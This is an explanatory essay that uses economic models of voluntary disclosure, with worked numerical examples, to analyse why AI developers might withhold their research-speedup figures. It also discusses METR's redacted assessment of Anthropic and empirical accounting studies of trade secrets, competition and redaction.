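Suppose the specialist thinks a developer's speedup is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, an average of 1.5. If developers at 1.2 stay silent 90% of the time and those at 1.8 stay silent 60% of the time, silence raises the chance of the lower figure to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and lowers the expected speedup only to 1.44. If developers at 1.8 instead stay silent just 10% of the time, the chance of the lower figure rises to 90% and the expected speedup falls to 1.26.

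A developer's silence about its research speedup is much stronger evidence of a bad figure when companies with good figures usually publish them. While few developers publish an overall speedup, its absence is weak evidence about any one of them. Anthropic has urged other companies to publish comparable measurements. If most of them began to include a speedup that outsiders could check, the rest would find it harder to explain leaving it out. An outside group could help bring this about sooner by keeping a public table of each developer's research speedup, marked "not reported" where there is none.

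## When disclosure helps rivals: proprietary costs

Even a developer with a high, checkable speedup may keep it quiet, because its rivals read the same publications as its investors. A proprietary cost is the loss a firm suffers when rivals or others use its disclosures against it. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed how such a cost stops unravelling partway. In his model, the manager has private information about the firm's value and discloses it only if that raises the price investors will pay. Investors know this, so they pay less when the manager stays silent. Zhu (2015) attributes the partial unravelling to the cost of disclosure in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on the model.

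### Verrecchia's threshold

Take the developer whose speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and suppose that publishing the figure costs it a fixed amount c, measured on the same scale as the price. Investors know about the cost, so they pay x − c for a developer that publishes a speedup of x. They pay a silent developer the average of the speedups below the disclosure threshold T, which is (1 + T)/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

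T − c = (1 + T)/2, so T = 1 + 2c.

With a disclosure cost of c = 0.4, developers below 1.8 stay silent and investors value silence at 1.4. A developer at 1.9 gets 1.5 by publishing, more than it would get by staying silent, while a developer at 1.7 would get only 1.3. The threshold rises by twice the cost because each developer that falls silent raises the average of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the developer just above it. When c reaches 1, the threshold reaches 3 and no developer publishes. A developer at 3 would get 2 by publishing, the same amount investors pay when everyone is silent. In Verrecchia's own version, values follow a bell curve with no upper limit, so some firms disclose however high the cost.

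Silence still signals a low speedup in this model, though not as low as under full unravelling. At c = 0.4, silent developers have an average speedup of 1.4, compared with 2.4 for those that publish. A developer that cites commercial secrecy may therefore be honest about its reason and still have a low speedup, because a developer with a high enough speedup would have published despite the same cost.

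Publishing also costs developers as a group more than it earns them. Investors' valuations are right on average whether or not anyone publishes, so disclosure only moves investors' money from developers with low figures to developers with high ones, and the proprietary costs are a loss. At c = 0.4, 60% of developers publish, so the loss averages 0.24 per developer (0.6 × 0.4). Developers would do better on average if none of them published, but any developer with a figure above 2.4 would then gain by publishing. This calculation leaves out the benefit to others who could use the figures, including regulators and the public.

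*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), a note that extends these models, summarises a 1990 paper in which Verrecchia found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it hurts the firm more. Suppose a developer's estimate of its speedup is correct half the time and is otherwise a random number between 1 and 3, and nobody can tell which. Investors then move only halfway from the average of 2 towards any figure it publishes, so they value a reported 3 at 2.5 before subtracting the cost. With c still at 0.4, the threshold rises from 1.8 to 2.6, and the share of developers that stay silent rises from 40% to 80%. Since even the best estimates of a research speedup are rough, a modest proprietary cost could keep most developers from publishing theirs.

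### When the cost rises with the speedup

A fixed cost is hard to defend for speedup figures, because rivals gain little from studying a developer that AI has barely helped and may gain a lot from studying one whose research goes three times faster. Suppose instead that a developer with speedup x loses a fraction k of its gain above 1 by publishing, or k(x − 1).

A developer at the threshold T keeps (1 − k)(T − 1) of its gain if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets credit for the average gain of the silent group, (T − 1)/2. If k is below one half, publishing is better at any threshold, so the unravelling continues down to 1 and every developer discloses. If k is above one half, silence is better even for a developer with a speedup of 3, and nobody discloses. The cutoff is one half only because all speedups are equally likely, and other distributions would move it.

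At k = 0.4, the cost averages 0.4 across all developers, the same as in the fixed-cost example, yet everyone publishes. The fixed cost kept two-fifths of developers silent because it was as high for those with little to gain as for everyone else, whereas a proportional cost is lowest for them. A proportional cost also means that either all developers publish or none do. If k rose from 0.45 to 0.55, perhaps because rivals became better at copying, every developer would stop publishing.

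The cost of disclosure can also rise more steeply than the speedup, in which case the best developers may be among those that stay silent. Suppose there are three types of developer.

| Speedup | Probability | Cost of publishing | Value if it publishes | Value if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.39 | Silent |
| 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.39 | Publishes |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.39 | Silent |

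An investor should think a silent developer 86% likely to have a speedup of 1.2 and 14% likely to have 2.5. The value of silence is the weighted average of the two, (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.5)/0.7, or about 1.39, which is correct on average but matches neither type. The middle developer publishes because 1.5 is more than that. The weakest stays silent because 1.39 is above its true value. The strongest also stays silent, although 1.39 is far below its true value, because publishing would cost it more than being undervalued does.

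Costs like these are plausible if anyone can get a speedup of 1.6 by buying coding agents, but a speedup of 2.5 requires a method that rivals have not found. The best developer here keeps quiet only to protect its method, and would willingly tell investors its speedup if rivals could not find out. The best restaurants in Maricopa County, by contrast, may have kept quiet to look confident.

Investors' expectations also affect whether a developer publishes. Suppose the top developer's cost is 1.2 instead of 1.4, so that publishing would leave it with 1.3. If investors expect it to stay silent, they value a silent developer at 1.39, so it stays silent. If they expect it to publish, they assume that any silent developer has a speedup of 1.2 and value it accordingly, so the top developer publishes. Both outcomes are stable, so disclosure could differ between two industries with identical costs.

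### What a rival learns from a figure and from its evidence

A speedup figure alone can help a rival decide whether, and how much, to invest in automating its own research. Suppose a rival could move computing power worth 1 from its customers to its research agents, and would gain 3 if the approach works and nothing if it fails. If the rival puts the chance of success at one in four, it expects a gain of 0.75 and doesn't move the computing power. A credible report that another developer's research goes twice as fast would lead it to invest. But if the rival already puts the chance at one in two, it expects a gain of 1.5 and invests with or without the report.

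The leading developers were probably in the second position by late 2026. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, so the company hardly needed a figure from Anthropic to know that agents were worth having. The size of the figure could still affect how much a rival spends, since a speedup of 3 would justify moving more chips than a speedup of 1.2. A bare figure is probably more useful to developers further behind that still doubt the approach. Some developers may even want rivals to see a high figure, hoping to discourage them.

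The evidence behind the figure is useful to almost any rival, whatever it already believes. If a developer tried twenty ways of using agents in training and three worked, a rival that learns which three can skip the other seventeen. A record of where research gets stuck would help the rival decide whether to hire people, buy chips or improve its tools. Rivals can also estimate the figure in other ways, such as testing the models a developer releases, but they cannot reconstruct its failed experiments that way.

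A headline number may therefore tell rivals little, even when the evidence behind it would help them a lot. But investors have little reason to believe a number without evidence. One solution is for an outside evaluator to study the evidence in private and publish only a conclusion. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it lets evaluators in partly because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the material could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like information about compute and training.

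In the threshold model, an evaluator's headline conclusion can bring out far more information than a demand for full evidence, even if investors only half believe it. If publishing the full evidence costs 1, no developer does it. If publishing the headline costs only 0.1, but investors give it half weight because they cannot check it, only a fifth of developers stay silent.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

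METR's November 2026 assessment is the clearest example of such an arrangement. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for data analysis.

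METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither sought nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's estimate of a doubled pace uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. It covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, which leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing what to study next. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

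The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got a wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, by changing other assumptions, including the distribution of task difficulty, and found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

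METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming a poorer guide to further progress because its models increasingly score close to the maximum.

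The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so its estimate of 80% for AI applies only to the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now test many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

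METR's doubling is in how fast models improve, so it must be converted into a research speedup. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, reasons that since training compute has not grown faster, research into better algorithms must have sped up by more than the models did, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. That range includes every cause of the acceleration. If only the 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI is counted, models improve 1.8 times as fast as they otherwise would, which implies a research speedup of about 2.2 on Redwood Research's weights (2/3 × 2.2 + 1/3 = 1.8). If METR's figure of 1.3 or 3 is closer to the truth than its doubling, the same method gives 1.4 or 3.4. Even the best outside assessment to date therefore leaves open most of the example's range from 1 to 3.

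### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely. Anthropic's redactions, which it made to avoid speeding up other developers, were in the supporting evidence.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. The table below sets each withheld item beside METR's closest published finding. The last column gives an inference about how a rival might use the missing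 evidence.

| Withheld | Closest published finding | Possible use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before | See which parts of training have improved most |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration | Judge how much to spend on better algorithms rather than bigger training runs |
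| Details of bottlenecks | No obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year | Avoid spending on steps that do not hold research back |
| Forecasts | None for future models | Time its own releases |
| Reasons for crediting AI | AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | Decide how much compute to give its own agents |

The pattern mostly fits a company protecting itself from rivals, because the withheld items would help a competitor decide what to do, while the published ones mostly describe results. Anthropic even let METR report an informal Slack poll in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a rival could do little with it.

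Anthropic has since defended the redactions twice. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged in a post that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster, according to an Associated Press account relayed by Brinsa. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, gives the same commercial reason in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of the British Parliament. White broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and calls the difficulty of verifying them a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

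Publishing would hurt Anthropic by helping its rivals, while much of the benefit would go to people who pay it nothing. A company can judge that harm correctly and still withhold more than is good for the public. METR itself says that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgment. METR's conclusion may be enough for an investor who wants one number, but researchers who want to improve the method need to see how METR reached it.

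### Whether the redactions also hide weak or embarrassing evidence

Rivals and sceptics often most want to see the same evidence. Estimates of algorithmic progress could help another developer plan its research, but they could also reveal that Anthropic's case for AI-driven acceleration is thin. Anthropic's stated reason may therefore be true but incomplete.

Anthropic's earlier reporting gives some reason for suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

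The November assessment differs because METR, rather than Anthropic, summarised the evidence. If the redacted material was weak, METR knew that when it chose its estimate and wide range. A reader who trusts METR therefore has no reason to adjust the estimate because of the redactions. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, but raising the estimate for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

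Anthropic left in some awkward material, so METR was able to publish the lower estimate of 1.4 and the staff disagreement about AI's role. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although the company's public report had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research.

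Evidence that METR never saw is a bigger concern, because it could not affect the estimate. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic had published its own figure for safety's share of research compute two months earlier, so confirming it would have told rivals little new. The company may have feared that even a confirmation would expose more detailed records, which it considers commercially sensitive. It may also have disliked the check's likely result. The public record does not show which, but fear of rivals explains this decision less well than it explains the redactions.

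METR has incentives of its own. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures count in METR's favour, but they also show how much readers must rely on the evaluator when nobody else can see the evidence.

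An outsider can infer very little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions alone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the missing material contains something embarrassing. If a company with only trade secrets to protect would redact the material 90% of the time, and one with something embarrassing as well would do so 95% of the time, seeing the redactions should raise the reader's estimate only to 31%.

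A request to see the material in confidence is a better test, because confidentiality removes most of the proprietary cost. In the letter of 4 December, White declined to give the parliamentary committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out sharing it privately, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

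Suppose a company with only trade secrets to protect would agree to such a request half the time, and one with something embarrassing to hide would agree a tenth of the time. A refusal would then raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is hiding something embarrassing from 30% to about 44%, and agreement would lower it to about 8%. Even after a refusal, the company would more likely have only trade secrets to protect, since such a company might reasonably fear a leak or similar requests from other legislatures.

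## Evidence from other industries on competition, trade secrets and disclosure

Anthropic's redactions are a single case, and outsiders cannot tell how far they reflect fear of rivals rather than other motives. Accounting researchers have studied how thousands of listed companies choose what to disclose. Most of their evidence suggests that firms withhold information rivals could use, but tougher competition has sometimes led firms to disclose more.

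### Why proprietary costs are hard to measure

Companies don't report what a disclosure would cost them, so researchers usually estimate this "proprietary cost" from industry concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate sales. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, explain that this works badly because a concentrated industry may have high or low proprietary costs, depending on whether its firms worry about existing competitors or new ones, and whether they compete on price or on capacity. Many studies also calculated concentration from listed companies alone, and many of their results no longer held when other researchers used census data that included private companies.

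Competition also affects what a firm gains by disclosing. In an industry with many firms, investors learn about each one from the others' reports, so each has less reason to publish its own. A researcher could easily attribute the low disclosure to fear of rivals instead. Managers may also have personal reasons for secrecy. A company that won't report profits by division may be hiding a very profitable division from competitors. But its total profit is public, so it must also be hiding a weak division, perhaps from its own shareholders.

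*Proprietary costs and the equity financing choice* (2024) offers a direct index of each firm's proprietary information. The paper tests the index partly against the older indirect measures, so the index still has some of their problems.

The more convincing studies use an outside event that changes competition or the protection of secrets for some firms but not others, and compare how disclosure changes in the two groups. If disclosure falls by five percentage points among the affected firms and rises by one point among the rest, the estimated effect is a fall of six points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that disclosure in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

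### What firms hide when the law protects their secrets

Some American states recognise the inevitable disclosure doctrine, under which a court can stop an employee who knows a company's trade secrets from joining a rival, on the grounds that the employee could not do the new job without using them. State courts have adopted the doctrine at different times since the 1970s, and Li and colleagues used these adoptions to study whether firms name their customers, information that is more useful to competitors than to investors. Firms named fewer customers after their state adopted the doctrine. The drop was larger in volatile industries, in industries that new competitors could easily enter, and among firms that depended less on outside finance.

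One explanation for why firms become more secretive when the law protects their secrets better is that publishing hurts them more when rivals have no other way to learn the secret. Suppose a developer would lose 0.8 if rivals learned its method, on the scale used for the earlier examples, but they already have a 75% chance of learning it from departing staff. Publishing then adds an expected loss of only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If a court ruling cuts that chance to 25%, the added loss rises to 0.6. In the fixed-cost version of Verrecchia's model, the share of developers that stay silent would rise from 20% to 60%. Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues (2015) found that the doctrine did reduce the risk of rivals obtaining a firm's secrets.

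Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, found that firms disclosed less about customers and products after their state recognised the doctrine, but volunteered more information of other kinds. Li and Li (2020), in *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information*, found that firms also issued earnings forecasts more often and for periods further ahead.

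*The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) found the same substitution using a different legal change, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that states passed at different times. Glaeser also used firms' annual reports and later lawsuits to measure how much they relied on secrecy. Firms that came to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and more of other kinds, which left outsiders knowing less overall. A rise in the number of figures a company publishes is therefore poor evidence that it is becoming more open.

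The Act also affected patents, which require an inventor to explain how an invention works. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) associates the Act with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and smaller reductions later. The effect was larger for companies with high profit margins and heavy research spending, and for those in places where courts were less willing to enforce noncompete agreements.

Both legal changes are imperfect experiments. Dogan and Slater, in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, call the doctrine one of the most controversial and poorly understood in trade secret law, so some managers may not have known whether their state recognised it. Klasa and colleagues also found that firms took on more debt after their state recognised the doctrine. Firms with more debt may publish more forecasts to reassure lenders, so debt rather than greater secrecy could explain part of the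 rise in forecasts, but it would not explain why the same firms stopped naming customers.

### When competition reduces disclosure

Cuts in import tariffs expose domestic firms to more foreign competition. Huang, Jennings and Yu (2017), in *Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts*, studied large cuts in American tariffs and found that the affected firms issued significantly fewer forecasts of their annual earnings. The drop was larger where imports rose more and where a forecast was likely to be more useful to rivals. Ryou, Tsang and Wang, in *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures*, found that tariff cuts also led firms to publish fewer and shorter reports on social responsibility.

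Firms can also respond to competition by being vague. *Industry Peer Competition and Management Earnings Forecasts* links stronger competition to forecasts that give a range instead of a single figure, especially among firms that lead in sales or do research. If firms use ranges to withhold information from rivals, investors who follow Grossman's rule and assume the bottom of any range are being too harsh.

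Earnings forecasts are an imperfect test of proprietary costs. Li and colleagues point out that it is unclear what competitive advantage a company loses by forecasting its earnings shortly before it announces them. A sudden rise in imports could also make profits harder to predict, and managers might then publish fewer forecasts simply because they were less confident in them.

### When competition increases disclosure

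Patents respond to tariffs in the opposite way. *Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2021) examined 206,636 successful US patent applications that listed companies filed between November 2000 and December 2006. A company that also wanted patents abroad had to let its application become public within 18 months. Other companies could keep theirs secret until the patent office reached a decision. On average, applications became public after 446 days, although companies could have waited 949.

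Companies facing more competition for customers published their patent applications sooner. Glaeser and Landsman estimate that a 1% cut in the tariff rate shortened the delay before publication by 0.6%, or less than three days for the average application. An increase of one standard deviation in industry concentration, a typical difference between industries, was associated with about three more months of delay. Tariff increases and decreases had effects of similar size. This counts against the possibility that secretive companies had lobbied for protection, because companies seldom lobby for lower tariffs on their competitors.

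Glaeser and Landsman argue that publishing a patent early deters competitors from pursuing a product they won't be able to copy. Consistent with this, when a company published sooner, its competitors' products became less similar to its own. If companies had mainly been advertising inventions for competitors to license, the products should have become more similar.

Henry Ford used the same tactic without relying on patents. The moving assembly line cut the time to build some Model T components by almost 90%. Ford kept a technical journalist from writing about the new factory until he was ready, then openly told competitors how well it worked. More than a decade later, the closest competitor on price still charged almost 30% more. Openness was fairly safe for Ford because competitors could not quickly reproduce what they read about.

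Companies need to be more careful about what they disclose when their rivals work on similar technology than when their rivals compete for the same customers. Glaeser and Landsman note that Apple and Intel work on similar technology but do not compete to sell chips, while Apple and Nokia competed to sell phones. On one measure, based on how often later patents cite an invention, companies facing more technological competition published later, but there was no relation on a second measure. AI developers compete for customers and work on the same technology, so they have reason to publicise a high speedup and to hide how they achieved it.

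The patent evidence is also limited to successful applications by listed companies. Patents protected those inventions by law, whereas a developer that publishes an unpatented way of organising its research agents cannot stop others from using it. Some companies may have published early through inertia, because under American law an application normally becomes public after 18 months unless a company that is not filing abroad asks for secrecy. But inertia would not easily explain why the timing changed with tariffs.

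Disclosure can also reduce competition. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) studies the American law that introduced the 18-month rule in 2000. Before then, a patent application stayed confidential unless the patent office granted it. After the change, the companies it affected more wrote more about cooperation, relative to competition, in their annual reports. Their markups and operating margins also rose. In the paper's model, public applications show companies what their rivals are working on, so they can avoid competing directly without an explicit agreement.

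Boot and Vladimirov's measure of cooperation is indirect, because a company can write about partnerships without competing any less. They checked it against the 2013 closure of four of the US Justice Department's seven regional antitrust offices. The measure rose for companies in the affected regions, as one would expect if weaker enforcement made cooperation safer.

After the 2000 law, patents on inventions that improve existing technology also became much more common relative to patents on inventions that break with existing technology. Companies with moderately attractive prospects for a breakthrough patented less and relied more on secrecy, while those with weak or very strong prospects patented more. So companies with more valuable inventions are not always more secretive.

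The other studies that Boot and Vladimirov survey have similarly mixed results. Berger, Choi and Tomar found that companies became more profitable when they disclosed less about their costs, as the theory of proprietary costs predicts. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke found that making companies publish their accounts reduced profits and innovation at small firms but increased both at large ones.

A company that is behind in a patent race may publish its methods so that rivals cannot patent them. The America Invents Act of 2011 gave patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent, which started a rush to file. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2024) finds that companies filed fewer patents in areas where they lagged, and that companies short of money published more scientific papers. AI developers may have a similar motive if they fear that a competitor will patent a research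 method and charge them for it, but there is little sign that patents matter much to the methods behind research speedups.

### What companies black out or leave blank

Listed companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but can redact details that would help competitors. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies were more likely to redact if they were in a competitive industry or losing money, and less likely if they were issuing long-term debt. Redaction also reduced trading in the companies' shares, and it widened the gap between buying and selling prices because traders feared dealing with someone better informed.

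Redaction is common among companies about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in late 2026. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises a study by Boone, Floros and Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. Those that did tended to be younger, spend more on research and have venture capital backing.

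Shares in companies that redacted information rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than shares in companies that redacted nothing. The average rise was about 21%. A large first-day rise means the company sold its shares too cheaply, so an extra seven points on a $1 billion sale is worth about $70 million to the buyers.

Boone and co-authors also found that the redacting companies were more profitable than their industry peers over the next three years, that they grew faster, and that their insiders sold shares more slowly. This suggests that many of the redactions protected something valuable. But fast-growing companies may have more secrets, so the results do not show that redaction improved their performance.

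Other redactions hide bad news. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* finds that redaction requests tended to precede poor performance when investors were betting unusually heavily against the company's shares, and good performance when such bets were low. Outsiders who want to know why a developer has redacted something could therefore look at what was happening to the company at the time, such as whether it had just missed a target.

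Oversight also affects how much companies disclose. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon) finds that companies redacted contracts more often after 2019, when the SEC began letting them do so without its prior approval. Trading by insiders after redacted filings also became more pronounced, which suggests that some of the redacted details were important to investors.

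A company can also leave a figure out. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, studied companies whose accounts gave no figure for research and development (R&D) spending. Of these, 10.5% received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported spending nothing. Their patent filings resembled those of all but the most active 5–10% of companies that did report R&D spending. They were also more likely to start reporting it after outside events forced them to change auditors, so at least some of them probably had R&D spending all along.

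The same pattern appears outside the United States. In *Mismeasuring Innovation Around the World*, which covers 29 countries, companies that held patents but reported no R&D figure averaged 23.69 patents a year, compared with 25.73 for companies that reported research spending. Treating each blank as zero would badly underestimate the research done by these non-reporting companies. For the same reason, an analyst should not assign a speedup of 1, meaning no speedup, to an AI developer that publishes no figure. The auditor result also suggests that pressure from an outside examiner can lead some companies to report figures they would otherwise leave blank.

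### What listed companies volunteer about AI

In *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, Cao, Liu and colleagues found that the share of listed American companies mentioning AI in their annual reports rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023. They searched the reports for keywords, then had ChatGPT read the surrounding text and classify how each company used AI.

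Companies with a larger share of AI-skilled employees were more likely to make these statements, which suggests they were not just fashionable talk. Larger, younger and more highly valued companies were also more likely to make them. Companies that mentioned AI tended to grow faster in sales and employment the following year, even after Cao and colleagues accounted for the companies' AI staff. But these are correlations, and a company that expects to grow may also be keener to discuss new technology.

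The study offers little evidence on whether a company would publish a speedup, because it covers whether companies describe their use of AI, not whether they report how much they gain from it. Also, most of the companies use AI to improve products or operations in other industries, so their rivals learn less from a description than one frontier developer would learn from another's account of its research agents.

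### How far the evidence applies to frontier developers

The results of these studies could be different for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and they watch one another closely. Difference-in-differences studies rely on the assumption that a change affecting one firm does not alter how the others behave, which is reasonable for thousands of firms but not for five or six direct competitors. If Anthropic published a speedup, OpenAI might publish one only because its own silence had become more noticeable.

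Most of the studies also cover listed companies. Private firms account for half of private-sector economic activity but have historically been hard to study, according to *Private Firms and the Economic Role of Accounting* (Bernard and Sutherland, 2025). A developer with a few large backers can show them its speedup in confidence. Glaeser and Landsman found some evidence of this in how quickly companies published patents. Each additional shareholder with at least 5% of a company was associated with a 9.4% longer delay, while companies that relied more on outside capital published sooner. A developer that moves from private funding to the stock market therefore has more reason to publish a speedup, because it can no longer brief most of its investors privately.

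Staff move easily between developers, many of which are in California. A California appeal court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, as FindLaw reports, and many other states have also rejected it. The studies of the doctrine therefore describe a protection that these developers lack. If rivals can learn a secret by hiring someone, a company loses less by publishing it. But *Can You Keep a Secret?* finds that firms appear to rely more on trade secrets after states ban noncompete agreements, so easy movement between employers can also make a company more guarded. Mobility probably reduces what a company loses by publishing a total that many employees already know. The reduction is smaller for detailed records of failed experiments, which no single employee could remember.

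AI research secrets also lose their value quickly. Suppose publishing a figure today would cost a developer 0.8, and that cost halves every six months. In the fixed-cost example, 80% of developers would withhold the figure today, 40% after six months and 20% after a year. This ignores that an old speedup is also less useful to investors. The 446 days that the average patent application stayed secret would be a long time in AI, where Google DeepMind alone released four models in seven weeks in late 2026. A developer might therefore publish last quarter's figure while keeping this quarter's secret.

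Some of the studies also help predict whether a developer would publish its total speedup but not its methods. The predictions in the table are inferences, because none of the studies measured research speedups.

| Finding | Total speedup | Methods and bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger trade secret protection led firms to name fewer customers and issue more forecasts (Li and colleagues; Li and Li) | More disclosure | Less disclosure |
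| Reliance on secrecy shifted disclosure towards non-proprietary information (Glaeser) | More disclosure, if rivals gain little from the total | Less disclosure |
| Tariff cuts reduced earnings forecasts (Huang and colleagues) | Less disclosure as competition grows | No direct prediction |
| Competition for customers sped up patent publication (Glaeser and Landsman) | More disclosure, if it discourages rivals | More disclosure only if rivals cannot copy the method |
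| Companies redacted contracts before selling shares, despite a lower sale price (Boone) | No direct prediction | Less disclosure |

The trade secret studies most clearly predict that developers will disclose totals but not methods. METR's assessment of Anthropic fits that prediction well, since it gave the overall pace but withheld the bottlenecks. The main reason to doubt the prediction is the tariff study, in which competition reduced the publication of even totals. But leading developers would probably learn less from a rival's total than from its methods, so a developer has less to lose by publishing the total.

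## When outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has measured

A developer with no fear of rivals may still stay silent if outsiders cannot tell whether it has measured its speedup. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this situation in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988. In their model, investors know only the probability that the manager has learned the firm's value, and a manager who has not learned it cannot prove that. Even though disclosure costs nothing, the unravelling stops partway because a silent manager may have nothing to report.

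Smith notes that the model also applies to a manager who knows the value but cannot convey it credibly. This case fits research speedups, since most developers probably have a rough guess but no estimate that an outsider could check.

### The threshold when ignorance is possible

Take the developer whose speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and suppose it has measured the speedup with probability p. A developer that has not measured is worth the average, 2. One that has measured and found a figure below the disclosure threshold T stays silent, and such developers are worth (1 + T)/2 on average. The share of figures below T is (T − 1)/2, so investors value silence at

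[2(1 − p) + p × (T − 1)/2 × (1 + T)/2] / [(1 − p) + p × (T − 1)/2].

A developer at the threshold is indifferent, so this value must equal T. Rearranging gives

(1 − p)(2 − T) = p(T − 1)²/4.

The left side is how much the developers that have not measured pull the value of silence above T, and the right side is how much the ones hiding low figures pull it below. The two balance at

T = 1 + 2r/(1 + r), where r = √(1 − p).

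In this example r is also the share of silent developers that really have not measured.

| Chance that a developer has measured | Threshold | Measured developers that stay silent | Silent developers that have not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.83 | 41% | 71% |
| 75% | 1.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 96% | 1.33 | 17% | 20% |
| 99% | 1.18 | 9% | 10% |

Even when 96% of developers have measured, a sixth of those hide their figures. When 75% have measured, investors value a developer with a speedup of 1.2 at 1.67 if it stays silent, because they cannot distinguish it from developers that have not measured. Investors also value the developers that have not measured at 1.67, instead of the 2 they would assign if they could tell the two groups apart.

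Doubt about whether a developer has measured can, by itself, keep only below-average figures hidden. Even if almost nobody had measured, investors would value a silent developer at no more than 2, so any developer with a figure above 2 would publish. A proprietary cost can keep much higher figures hidden, and the cost and the doubt together hide more than either does alone. If publishing costs 0.4 and 75% of developers have measured, the threshold for publishing is 2.13, compared with 1.8 for the cost alone and 1.67 for the doubt alone.

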